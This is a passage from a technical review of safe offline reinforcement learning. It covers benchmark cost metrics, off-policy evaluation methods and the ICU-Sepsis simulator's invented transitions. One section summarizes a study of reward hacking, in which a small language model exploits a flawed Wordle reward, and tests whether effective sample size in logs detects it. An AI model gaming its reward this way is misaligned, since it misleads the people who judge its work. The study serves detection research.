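Two papers from autumn 2026 each report a method that passes every task it was tried on. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all 38 tasks with a cost limit of 10, and its method, QPT, was the only one of nine to pass them all. QPT resembles CDT but also learns separate Q values for reward and cost. At each step it proposes several actions, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward.

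Safe cloning passed 37 tasks, nearly as many as QPT. QPT's advantage was therefore almost entirely in reward, where it beat safe cloning on 33 of the 37 tasks that both passed. The gap was largest in driving, where the average reward was 0.71 for QPT and 0.36 for safe cloning.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, used 26 of the tasks, with cost limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. Their method, FOCAL, trains the policy to raise reward in states that look feasible and to reduce future violations in states that don't. FOCAL and FISOR both stayed within the limits on all 26 tasks, so they could be ranked only by reward. FOCAL earned more on 16 tasks, less on nine, and the same on one. On the driving tasks, FISOR's average reward was slightly higher (0.36 against 0.35) and its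 average cost much lower (0.25 against 0.70). Ranking by reward ignores this difference in cost, which would matter to many buyers of a self-driving car.

FISOR's perfect record in Keswani and colleagues' comparison depends on which tasks they chose. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, FISOR failed five tasks: the four circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and one in which the point agent has to reach goals. Keswani and colleagues included none of these five.

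An algorithm can pass in one study and fail in another, even on the same task. With a cost limit of 5, FISOR's normalized cost on the ball's running task was 1.28 in Chemingui and colleagues' experiments and 0.00 in Keswani and colleagues'. On the drone's running task, it was 2.52 and 0.55, respectively. Both teams used the published code, with three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. A pass or fail on so few runs is weak evidence about an algorithm.

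Hu and colleagues' comparison is the broadest, and it gives some idea of which tasks still separate methods:

| Tasks | Methods that passed (of 9) | Rewards of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Car, circle (2, Safety-Gymnasium) | 2 | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Point, circle (2) | 5 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| Buttons (4) | 3 or 4 | −0.33 to 0.13 |
| Driving (9) | 8 or 9 | −0.07 to 0.97 |
| Car, running (1) | 9 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

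The circle tasks separate methods by cost and, to some extent, by reward. The button tasks separate safe methods from unsafe ones, but they are little help in ranking the safe methods, because hardly any of those earn a useful reward. Nearly every method meets the safety limit on the driving tasks, so these tasks separate methods by reward. The car's running task is close to saturated, with six methods scoring 0.98 or 0.99.

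These counts probably make the weaker methods look better than they are, because Hu and colleagues reported the configuration of each method with the best test result, preferring safe ones. Selected this way, BCQ-Lag had an average cost of about 9 on the easiest road with sparse traffic, compared with 70 in Keswani and colleagues' experiments. Some entries are also doubtful, because all 24 figures for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and another method, COptiDICE, on the button tasks are identical to those that Liu and colleagues obtained with looser limits. The three methods fail those tasks either way, but the sizes of their failures can't be compared with the rest of the table.

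### Equal averages, unequal risks

Suppose the cost limit is 5. Policy A incurs a cost of 4 in every episode. Policy B incurs no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 80 in the other 5%.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 4 | 4 |
| Normalized cost | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Episodes over the limit | 0% | 5% |
| Episodes with any cost | 100% | 5% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 4 | 40 |

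Both policies pass, and if their rewards are equal, they tie under DSRL's rule. Which one is better depends on what the cost measures. If it counts seconds spent slightly above a speed limit, B's rare episodes with a cost of 80 may be the bigger concern. If each unit is a collision, A has four in every episode, while B has none in 95% of episodes. Neither policy meets the requirement that every visited state be safe.

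A short test may not even measure the average cost correctly. In 20 episodes, policy B has a 36% chance of showing no cost and a 26% chance of averaging 8 or more, which would make it fail the test. Policy A always averages 4.

Something similar can happen between policies trained with the same algorithm. O3SRL passed the drone's running task with a normalized cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18 over three seeds. Since costs can't be negative, two of the policies must have had practically no cost and the third a cost of about twice the limit. CPQ's result on the ball's circle task, 1.11 with a standard deviation of 1.92, implies two policies with practically no cost and one at about 3.3 times the limit. O3SRL passed and CPQ failed, but in both cases a person who trained a single policy would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting an unsafe one.

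Average cost is a particularly poor measure for methods that aim for zero violations. FOCAL passed the ant's circle task in Bullet with a normalized cost of 0.76, or an average cost of 3.8 per episode. Keswani and colleagues state that their scores do not measure whether every state was safe. They also found that, on three Bullet tasks, FOCAL had classified between 12.5% and 25.7% of the chosen actions as safe at steps that preceded a violation in the same episode.

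A results table could show these differences by adding three measures to the usual means for each trained policy and each limit: the share of episodes over the limit, the share with any unsafe event, and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. These measures need more test episodes. A policy with no violations in 20 episodes could still have a violation rate of up to 14%, by the bound for clean records. The chance of missing all of policy B's high-cost episodes falls from 36% with 20 episodes to 0.6% with 100.

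## Can policies be ranked from logs without running them?

Most of the comparisons so far required running the policies, at least in a simulator. A hospital without a trustworthy simulator would have to run them on patients, so it may have to compare them using only its own treatment records.

Ranking policies by how closely their actions match the recorded ones works poorly. *Physical AI* cites a test on six versions of a robot policy, in which closeness to the recorded actions had an average correlation of 0.308 with success on the real robot, compared with 0.924 for success in a simulator made to look like the real scene. A policy can do well despite frequent differences from the recorded actions, and a few differences can be enough to cause a disastrous failure. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) therefore tries to estimate the return the policy would get.

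### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance sampling treats the log as a skewed sample of what the new policy would do, and corrects the skew with weights. Suppose the behavior policy μ took action a in state s with probability μ(a|s), and the new policy π would take it with probability π(a|s). The weight of a recorded episode is the product of these ratios over its steps:

w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

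With n recorded episodes, whose returns are R₁ to Rₙ, the estimate is

Ĵ(π) = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

For example, suppose clinicians randomly gave treatment B to 20 of 100 patients, and 16 of those 20 survived. A policy that always gives B has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 for those 20 patients and 0 for the others, so its estimated survival rate is 5 × 16 / 100 = 0.8.

The probability of an episode also depends on the probabilities of the environment's responses, but these are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so importance sampling needs no model of the environment. Its estimate is correct on average if μ sometimes takes every action that π might take and the probabilities μ(a|s) are known. Logs often lack these probabilities, and an error in estimating them carries over into every weight.

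A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. This introduces a small bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns.

### How quickly the usable episodes run out

Long episodes are a problem because the weights multiply across steps. Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly between two actions at every step, while the new policy is deterministic. At each step, on average half of the episodes that still match the new policy diverge from it, and their weight drops to 0.

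| Steps per episode | Expected matches in 10,000 episodes | Weight of each match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 5 | 313 | 32 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1,048,576 |

With 10 steps, a log of 10,000 episodes contains about 10 that say anything about the new policy. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses this loss:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If k episodes have equal weight and the rest have zero, the ESS is k, so here it is about 10. Uneven weights also reduce it. If 99 episodes have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the ESS is 3.9.

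A tester who can run the policies needs about 220 episodes of each to separate survival rates of 0.78 and 0.88. With only this log, the tester would need about 220 recorded episodes that match each policy. Getting that many matches takes roughly 225,000 recorded episodes if each has 10 steps, or 230 million if each has 20.

A high ESS doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate either, because it is calculated only from logged episodes. If the logging policy never took an action that the new policy depends on, none of the weights will show that the action is missing.

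### Estimating values instead

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the need for whole matching episodes. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a network Q(s, a) that gives arbitrary values.
2. For each recorded step, compute the same target as in value-based learning, r + γQ(s′, a′), with the new policy choosing a′.
3. Train the network to predict these targets, then compute new targets and repeat.
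4. Average Q over the recorded starting states, using the new policy's first actions.

Unlike value-based learning, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) keeps the policy fixed and doesn't search for the action with the highest value. It also doesn't need the behavior policy's action probabilities.

How much this helps depends on how much history each state records. If the ten-step task has one state per step, the log contains about 5,000 examples of the new policy's action at every step, and FQE can use all of them. If each state records the whole history, the last step has only about 10 relevant examples, and FQE has to generalize from other states. When the new policy chooses actions that the data doesn't cover, FQE's targets are guesses, as they are when a policy is trained offline.

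Model-based evaluation learns the environment's dynamics from the log and runs the policy in the learned model. Doubly robust estimators, such as the one that *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proposes, combine a value estimate with importance sampling. For a single decision, the estimate is

V̂(s) + w(r − Q̂(s, a))

where V̂(s) is the estimated value of the new policy and the second term corrects it with the recorded outcome. If the value estimates are good, r − Q̂ is small on average and large weights do less damage.

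### DOPE: estimators tested against known answers

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduces DOPE, a benchmark for testing which estimators work. Each task has a log and 10 to 96 policies of varying quality. Fu and colleagues ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes, so they could compare the estimates with nearly exact returns.

DOPE uses three measures. Absolute error is the distance between the estimated and true returns. Rank correlation compares the two orders and, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. Regret is the difference between the true return of the best policy and that of the policy the estimates would select. An invented example shows how far these can diverge:

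| Policy | True return | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 75 |
| C | 20 | −20 | 25 |

Estimator 1 is wrong by 40 every time, but it ranks the policies perfectly and has a regret of 0. Estimator 2 has an average error of only 6, but it would select policy B, which gives a regret of 10.

The benchmark has two parts. In the first, offline algorithms trained the candidate policies on the same varied data that the estimators receive, so the candidates tend to choose actions like those in the log. The second part uses D4RL datasets, and most of its candidates come from online training, so their actions may be quite different from the logged ones. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 on the first part and 0.25 on the second.

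On the first part, FQE and model-based evaluation clearly beat importance sampling on all three measures. On the second part, one version of FQE had the lowest error and regret, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. In the ant mazes, no estimator had a low error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

The two leading estimators on the first part also failed in different ways. The model-based estimator sometimes gave all policies similar values, while FQE sometimes severely overrated poor ones. FQE's error is more dangerous for someone about to deploy the top-ranked policy.

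Results from *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fit the same pattern. For policies trained with behavior cloning or another algorithm that stays close to the data, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG, which lacks that restriction, it was quite low on the hardest tasks. Rankings from logs are thus most reliable for policies that resemble the one that produced the logs.

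No known estimator is reliable on every task. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), each of the standard estimators had a negative rank correlation on at least one of 12 tasks. The paper's own method avoided this by learning to rank from other policies with known returns, but a hospital would not have such policies. Estimators also have settings, and *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that tuning them usually requires information from outside the log. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes choosing among candidate value functions by checking how closely each satisfies the Q update formula on the recorded data.

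### Declining to answer

DOPE scores an estimator on every policy, even when the log contains almost no information about it. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) lets the method abstain. Each question is which of two policies will earn more, given a starting state for each and a number of steps. The method returns an answer with a confidence value, and a user can ignore answers below a chosen confidence.

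Koul and colleagues wrote questions for four mazes and three robots, using D4RL data and four new policies per environment. They covered horizons of 10 to 50 steps and removed questions on which the true returns differed by less than 10. Their main method trained 100 models of the dynamics, ran both policies in each and took a vote. The share of models in the majority determined the confidence. Without abstaining, it got this share of the questions wrong:

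| Robot | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 19% | 38% | 43% |
| Hopper | 5% | 28% | 33% |
| Walker | 3% | 13% | 26% |

A coin flip would be wrong half of the time, so the votes on the half-cheetah were of little use over 50 steps. Koul and colleagues expected this decline because a model's errors accumulate with every simulated step. Their filter may also contribute, because the short questions that passed it were probably easier. An expert hopper earns about 3.2 per step, so a gap of 10 is nearly a third of its reward over 10 steps but only a sixteenth over 50.

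The confidence values were usually too coarse to pick out only the safest quarter of the answers, because more than half of the questions shared the top value.

It is also hard to tell whether the method abstained on the right questions. Koul and colleagues plot the error rate against the share of questions answered, and treat a smaller area under the curve as better. The curve starts at zero error for zero answers and joins its points with straight lines, so a method that was equally confident about everything would have an area of half its overall error rate. On the half-cheetah, this would be 0.187, lower than the voting method's 0.219. On the walker, the voting method's area was 0.068, lower than the 0.080 for equal confidence.

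### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Separating two policies can be easier than estimating either one's return. If an estimator is off by e_A for policy A and e_B for policy B, its estimate of the gap between their returns is off by e_A − e_B. Estimator 1 in the example above made the same error for every policy, so it estimated every gap correctly.

Random errors can cancel in the same way:

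Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Suppose the estimated values of two policies each have a standard error of 10. The difference between them has a standard error of 14.1 if their errors are independent, but only 4.5 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) uses this correlation to compare recommendation policies by estimating the difference directly. If a new policy acts like the current one for most users, those users contribute the same error to both estimates, and that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

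Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, measured how much the errors of a learned dynamics model cancel when it is used to compare policies. They used 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, cheetah running and walker walking. After 500 simulated steps, the model's ranking agreed well with the true one (Kendall's tau = 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker). For two policies from the same training run, the error in the estimated gap between them was 67% of their separate errors combined on the cheetah and 11% on the walker.

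Even when the overall ranking is good, the top-ranked policy can be a poor choice, because it is often one whose value the model happens to overestimate. A larger pool is more likely to include such a policy. On the walker, average normalized regret rose from 0.047 with 8 candidate policies to 0.083 with 32. On the cheetah, it was close to zero for both pool sizes.

Errors are least likely to cancel when one of the policies goes where the log has little data. Ariq and Ahmad continued training ten policies per task inside the fixed model. One cheetah policy's true return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while the model's estimate barely changed, from 371.6 to 372.9. This is a serious problem for policy selection, since people usually want to compare the current policy with a new one that acts differently. The errors in the two policies' estimates have less in common as the policies diverge.

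Some models also systematically overestimate the success of weak policies more than that of strong ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested models that generate video of what a robot would do, and found that the baseline models often showed failed grasps succeeding. A straight line fitted to their predictions puts a policy that succeeds 10% of the time at 18%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time at 82%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 70 points to 64. An improved model had a rank correlation of 0.937 with the true results.

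FQE has recently done better than such video models on long robot tasks. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a pretrained vision network and a program that classifies the final image as success or failure. In the simulated suite with the longest tasks, FQE's estimated return was off by 5.6%, compared with 54% to 69% for the three video models. One video model tended to score better policies lower, with a correlation of −0.24 between its scores and the true returns, compared with 0.88 for FQE.

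Deng and colleagues evaluated three policies on a real robot arm, using a log to which none of the three had contributed data. FQE's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true success rates, but those rates were 33%, 58.5% and 81%, so this tested coarse ranking. Every task also appeared in the log, and Deng and colleagues leave open whether FQE could rank policies on new tasks.

Ariq and Ahmad found the opposite on their two tasks. Choosing policies by FQE led to an average regret of 0.189 on the cheetah and 0.131 on the walker, compared with 0.0004 and 0.069 for the learned model. Their model predicted a few physical measurements instead of video, which is much easier. So someone with only a log can't assume that the estimator that works best on one kind of task will work best on another.

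Even a few real episodes may not be enough to identify the best policy. Ariq and Ahmad corrected the model's estimates with up to 64 real episodes per decision. The corrections often improved the choice, but their method could guarantee it had found the best policy in only 13.2% of cases on the cheetah and none on the walker. For actions that hardly appear in a log, *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) suggests reporting bounds on a policy's value instead of a single estimate.

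### Looking for reward hacking in Wordle logs

Importance sampling breaks down when a policy departs too far from the log, and that breakdown might be a useful warning. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, tested this idea on reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in the reward to earn more of it while doing worse at the real task. The study is small, with one short game, one small language model and a single random seed for the off-policy estimates.

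In Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks one in the wrong place. Limiting the game to 156 words made it possible to calculate every action probability exactly. The log held 2,000 games played by a well-behaved policy that chose a random word 15% of the time.

The study had two admission tests:

- **For a flawed reward.** The reward had to look reasonable before anyone optimized it. The well-behaved policy had to earn at least 1.5 times as much as a random one, and the reward needed a correlation of at least 0.30 with the true score, which gives more credit for solving a game quickly. A reward that valued yellow tiles above green ones passed, with 1.72 and 0.67. A reward for yellow tiles alone failed, with 0.79 and −0.16.
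- **For a hacked policy.** Compared with the policy from which its training started, it had to earn more of the flawed reward and have a lower true score.

Seven attempts to produce a hacked policy by reinforcement learning failed. The author then trained the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles, and four of the resulting policies passed the test. A fifth passed at first because its true score fell by 0.051, but the author withdrew it after two repetitions gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002.

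Judged by solve rate alone, one hacked policy would have looked better than its starting policy. It solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53.0% for the starting policy, but it took longer, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

Three of the four hacked policies were evaluated from the log. The table compares them with other policies and gives the effective sample size (ESS) as a share of the 2,000 games. The rule, set in advance, was to trust no estimate with a share below 0.05.

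| Policy | Flawed reward, measured | Estimated from the log | ESS share | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 | 5% |
| Worse player | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Better player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Hacked, severe | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 15% |
| Hacked, mild | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 | 16% |
| Hacked, solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 | 15% |

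All three hacked policies had an ESS share of 0.00, so fewer than 10 of the 2,000 games effectively counted for each. An alarm set at the ESS threshold would have flagged them, but it would also have flagged the better player, which was the best policy in the table and had a true score about twice the logging policy's. It would have missed the worse player, although the estimate for that policy correctly showed a low reward.

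An estimate with a low effective sample size (ESS) can still be accurate. The estimates for the better player and the severely hacked policy were correct to three decimal places, while the estimate for the mildly hacked policy was far too low. Someone with only the log could not have known which estimates to trust.

The last column of the table gives the share of a policy's chosen words that the logging policy would pick almost only by random exploration. This share is low for the harmless and better policies and high for the others, so the author suggests using it to decide which policies to test first. The withdrawn policy fits this pattern poorly because its true score had hardly changed, even though it chose rare words 12% of the time and had an ESS share of 0.00.

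The author tested whether the warning signs reflect hacking or just distance from the log by comparing the third hacked policy with a harmless one whose weights varied about as much. Several signs, including ESS, still told the two apart. However, none of the six met the author's criterion for being specific to hacking, which was that a sign's correlation with the estimated gap between flawed reward and true score be at least 0.15 stronger than its correlation with the variance of the weights. ESS came closest, with absolute correlations of 0.44 with the gap and 0.35 with the variance. For the hacked policy, the estimated gap was itself unreliable because it came from the same weights.

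In this study, a collapsed ESS justified testing a policy directly under controlled conditions, but not calling it unsafe. A high ESS wouldn't prove that a policy is safe either, because a hacked policy that exploits the reward with words the logging policy often uses might also have a high ESS. The study didn't test such a policy. If the log recorded only the flawed reward, even a perfect estimate would rank all three hacked policies above the logging policy, since each earned more of that reward than the logging policy's average of 0.396.

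## What if the benchmark had to invent part of its dynamics?

Hospital records contain no outcomes for treatments that nobody gave, but a simulator has to respond to every action a policy might choose. A simulator built from records therefore has gaps, and the method used to fill them can determine which policies tie. ICU-Sepsis is a good test case because there is a published account of which transitions come from the records.

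### From hospital records to a simulator

Choudhary and colleagues largely followed the recipe of the AI Clinician, a system for choosing sepsis treatments that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They grouped patients into states by 47 measurements, so each transition probability is a proportion. If clinicians gave a certain dose 40 times in one state, and in 10 of those cases the patient was in a particular other state four hours later, the probability of that transition is 0.25.

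The simulator's makers estimated what happens after a dose only if clinicians had given it more than 20 times in that state, and they removed states where no dose met this threshold. The remaining 713 states and 25 doses form 17,825 combinations, of which only 2,238 have enough records, or about three doses per state. The makers had to invent what happens after the other 15,587.

With the AI Clinician's threshold of five, the best policy in the simulator saves 96% of patients, compared with 77% in the records, and its episodes last almost twice as long as the real ones. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that such a policy exploits rare doses that were followed by good outcomes by chance. Raising the threshold removes many of these doses, but the benchmark then has to invent more of its dynamics.

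### Two rules and a tie

By default, ICU-Sepsis treats an unsupported dose as the average of the supported doses in that state. Its software also offers termination, which sends the patient straight to death. Alif, Mustari and Afrin compared the two rules in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* These are the survival rates they calculated:

| Policy | Averaging | Termination | Decisions that use an unsupported dose |
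|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0% |
| Clinicians | 0.782 | 0.416 | 12% |
| Random | 0.780 | 0.008 | 86% |

Under averaging, the clinicians and the random policy practically tie. Anyone can calculate each policy's value exactly from the probability tables, but a tester who ran the policies instead would need nearly a million simulated patients for each to detect the difference. The random policy does well because the simulator turns its strangest choices into a random pick among treatments that clinicians often gave to similar patients. Clinicians seldom made poor decisions, so such a pick is usually reasonable.

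Termination separates the two policies by 41 percentage points, but this gap mostly reflects how often each policy chooses a rare dose. Choudhary and colleagues reject death transitions partly because learning curves might mainly show how quickly an algorithm learns to avoid such doses. The clinicians' score of 0.416 is also implausible as a description of real care, because 77% of the actual patients survived.

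They think the simulator should not offer rare doses at all. They publish a list of the supported doses for each state, and averaging accommodates software that requires every action to be available in every state.

### Why averaging can't reward caution

Suppose a state has two supported doses, with survival rates of 90% and 70%. Averaging these gives every other dose a survival rate of 80%. In that state, a policy that always chooses an unsupported dose does exactly as well as one that chooses each supported dose half the time.

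The same construction turns any policy into one that uses only supported doses and has the same value. It divides the probability that the policy gives to unsupported doses in each state equally among the supported ones. The two policies have the same value because they move patients between states with the same probabilities.

This is awkward for a benchmark of offline RL, because many of the algorithms are designed to avoid poorly covered actions. Alif and colleagues tested a version of IQL that sometimes chose unsupported doses and a matching version that didn't. Both scored 0.7906 under averaging. Under termination, the version that chose unsupported doses scored 0.7801, while the other still scored 0.7906.

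Under both rules, some policy that uses only supported doses is at least as good as every other policy, so the benchmark can't measure the harm caution might do. If a rare treatment were in reality the best one for some patients, the benchmark would never penalize an algorithm for avoiding it.

### An interval instead of a score

Alif and colleagues therefore propose to report a range of values for each policy:

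- **Lower bound.** This is the policy's value under termination. Nothing can be worse than death in this simulator, so the true effects of the unsupported doses can only raise the value.
- **Upper bound.** This is the value under averaging. It holds if the unsupported doses have "no hidden benefit", meaning that giving one and then continuing with the policy is no better, on average, than giving the supported doses that the simulator averages. A rare treatment that works like the usual ones but carries some extra risk of death meets this condition.
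- **Upper bound without the assumption.** This is the lower bound plus the probability that the policy uses an unsupported dose at least once. It corresponds to a world in which every patient who receives such a dose survives.

Policy A certifiably beats policy B if A's lower bound is above B's upper bound. This result holds whatever the true effects of A's unsupported doses, and it needs the no-hidden-benefit assumption only for B. If A's lower bound is also above B's higher, assumption-free upper bound, the result doesn't need that assumption at all.

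| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.8751 | 0.8751 | 0.8751 |
| BCQ, supported doses only | 0.8034 | 0.8034 | 0.8034 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 0.7050 | 0.8015 | 0.8382 |
| IQL, supported doses only | 0.7906 | 0.7906 | 0.7906 |
| Clinicians | 0.4158 | 0.7818 | 0.8920 |
| Random | 0.0084 | 0.7801 | 0.9973 |

Without any assumption about rare doses, the best possible policy is certified to beat unrestricted BCQ, because 0.8751 is above 0.8382. The comparison between unrestricted BCQ and IQL with supported doses is undecided, because IQL's value is 0.7906 under every rule, which lies inside BCQ's interval of 0.7050 to 0.8015. BCQ is ahead under averaging and IQL is ahead under termination, and the released transitions don't show which rule is right.

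Some claims depend on the assumption. Restricted BCQ beats unrestricted BCQ if rare doses have no hidden benefit (0.8034 against 0.8015), but not without that condition (0.8034 against 0.8382). To measure how fragile such a claim is, Alif and colleagues introduce a parameter κ between 0 and 1 and certify A over B if

lower bound of A > upper bound of B + κE

where E is the distance between B's two upper bounds, the largest hidden benefit possible. At κ = 0 this is the test with the assumption, and at κ = 1 the test without it. For the two BCQ policies, E is 0.0367 and the claim fails once κ exceeds about 0.05. A hidden benefit of only 0.2 percentage points of survival would be enough to overturn it.

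The assumption-free test can also be too strict to be useful. It doesn't certify even the best possible policy over the clinicians, because 0.8751 is below 0.8920. But the claim that this policy is better holds until κ reaches about 0.85, so the clinicians could be better only if their rare doses had almost the largest benefit mathematically possible. The κ at which a claim stops holding is therefore more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

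For a broader test, Alif and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. They certified 72.9% of all pairs, but most of these pairs consisted of two policies that never use unsupported doses, so the filling rule could not affect them. Among pairs in which at least one policy uses such doses, they certified 46.3% with the assumption and 6.6% without it. Allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit reduced the 46.3% to 24.9%. Most rankings of such policies on ICU-Sepsis thus depend on an assumption about treatments that the records hardly cover.

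### Checking certified claims against the truth

Nobody knows the true effects of the missing doses in ICU-Sepsis, so Alif and colleagues applied the same procedure to an artificial sepsis simulator with 606 states and 8 actions. They simulated 2,000 or 10,000 hospital stays under a physician's policy, discarded the rarely used actions and filled the gaps. They could then compare each certified claim with the policies' true values.

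None of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when the exact transition probabilities were kept for the supported actions. The mathematics guarantees this result for 110,330 of them, so those comparisons mainly check the code. The other 41,907 depended on the no-hidden-benefit assumption and could have been wrong. On the pairs that the method left undecided, rankings by averaging were wrong 60.5% of the time and rankings by termination were wrong 15.7% of the time.

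These results favor termination because the simulated physicians mostly made good choices, so the actions they rarely took were mostly harmful. Alif and colleagues made rare actions beneficial in a second set of artificial problems. There, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that needed the assumption were wrong. The value of κ helped identify unreliable claims, since only 3% of the claims that survived beyond κ = 0.5 were wrong.

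### Errors in the recorded part

The interval accounts only for uncertainty in the invented transitions and treats the supported ones as exact. When Alif and colleagues estimated the supported transitions from simulated hospital stays, as a real benchmark must, 10.6% of the certified claims on the sepsis simulator were wrong.

Most of these errors did not involve the filling rule. When both policies used only supported actions, 14.4% of certified claims were wrong, compared with 2.7% of the other certified claims. Estimates from a few records are rough, and an algorithm that plans with them tends to choose actions that had lucky outcomes. With 2,000 hospital stays and a threshold of five, 89 certified comparisons ranked one of five algorithms above restricted IQL, although IQL was actually better in all of them.

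More records or a stricter threshold can help:

| Hospital stays | Threshold | Pairs certified | Certified claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 72.5% | 23.2% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 43.1% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 77.4% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 72.0% | 7.5% |

Another remedy is to widen the intervals to allow for estimation error. Across seven settings, doing this by repeatedly resampling the hospital stays cut the error rate from 11.0% to 2.4%, but it reduced the share of certified pairs from 80.2% to 49.6%. Resampling has no formal guarantee, and intervals with a valid 95% guarantee were so wide that they certified no pairs.

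Merging patients into states adds a different kind of error. Suppose a state contains 50 mildly ill patients, who all received drug A, and 50 severely ill patients, who all received drug B. If 45 of the mildly ill and 30 of the severely ill patients survived, the benchmark records survival rates of 90% for A and 60% for B. A policy that always gives A would then score 90%. But if only 40% of the severely ill patients would have survived on A, the policy's true survival rate is 65%, below the physicians' 75%. With more records of the same kind, the benchmark would estimate the same wrong survival rates more precisely.

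Alif and colleagues measured this effect by leaving diabetes out of the state description, although it affects how a patient responds and the physician could see it. The share of certified claims that were wrong rose from 7.5% to 43.7%. When they hid glucose but kept diabetes, only 2.2% were wrong, so the error rate depends on which information is left out. ICU-Sepsis compresses 47 measurements into a few hundred clusters, and no one can tell from the records how many of its rankings this reverses.

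### Can records show that a treatment policy is better?

Alif and colleagues state that benchmark returns, including their own, are not clinical evidence. ICU-Sepsis simulates patients from probability tables, so a policy's 88% survival rate there, or even a certified win, applies only to those tables. Researchers have also made claims about patients directly from the records, using off-policy evaluation to estimate a new policy's value. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues estimated that their policy could reduce hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points.

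Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, urged caution about such claims. Three of the seven authors had also worked on the AI Clinician. They asked whether the program had all the information that influenced the clinicians' decisions. If sicker patients receive fluids earlier and die more often, early fluids can look harmful. They also asked how many patients the evaluation effectively used. For one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. Finally, they asked whether the policy would behave as intended in practice, since a reward for good blood pressure alone might encourage excessive doses of vasopressors.

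Gottesman and colleagues still see some use for the records. They expect the method to be better at refining existing treatment than at discovering new approaches, because evaluations are more reliable for policies close to current practice.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how much the choice of evaluation method matters by comparing ten policies on sepsis records. They ran 17,550 evaluations, using nine measures, three rewards and 13 patient groups. With a reward based on an early-warning score, importance sampling put random dosing at −3.84, ahead of the clinicians' actual −4.39. Always giving the maximum dose ranked ninth of the ten policies by importance sampling but second by a doubly robust estimator.

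The best learning algorithm also changed with the reward. Deep Q-learning won most often with the early-warning reward, and CQL won most often with a reward for survival. With a reward based on organ failure, imitation beat all the RL algorithms.

Luo and colleagues recommend including simple policies as a check, arguing that an evaluation is probably unreliable if random dosing appears to beat clinicians. The near-tie on ICU-Sepsis shows that this check needs care, because "random" there means a random choice among common treatments. Luo and colleagues still see a sign that RL might help particular patients, because CQL did better than imitation on nearly every measure in a group whose risk was falling quickly but unevenly.

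A policy's statistically significant advantage may shrink when the reward accounts for patients' initial condition. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to evaluate a policy for preventing blood clots. The policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), or about 6% of one point on a seven-level disability scale, and it passed a standard test for hidden confounders. Rhee then replaced each patient's outcome in the reward with the difference between that outcome and a prediction from the patient's condition on arrival. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

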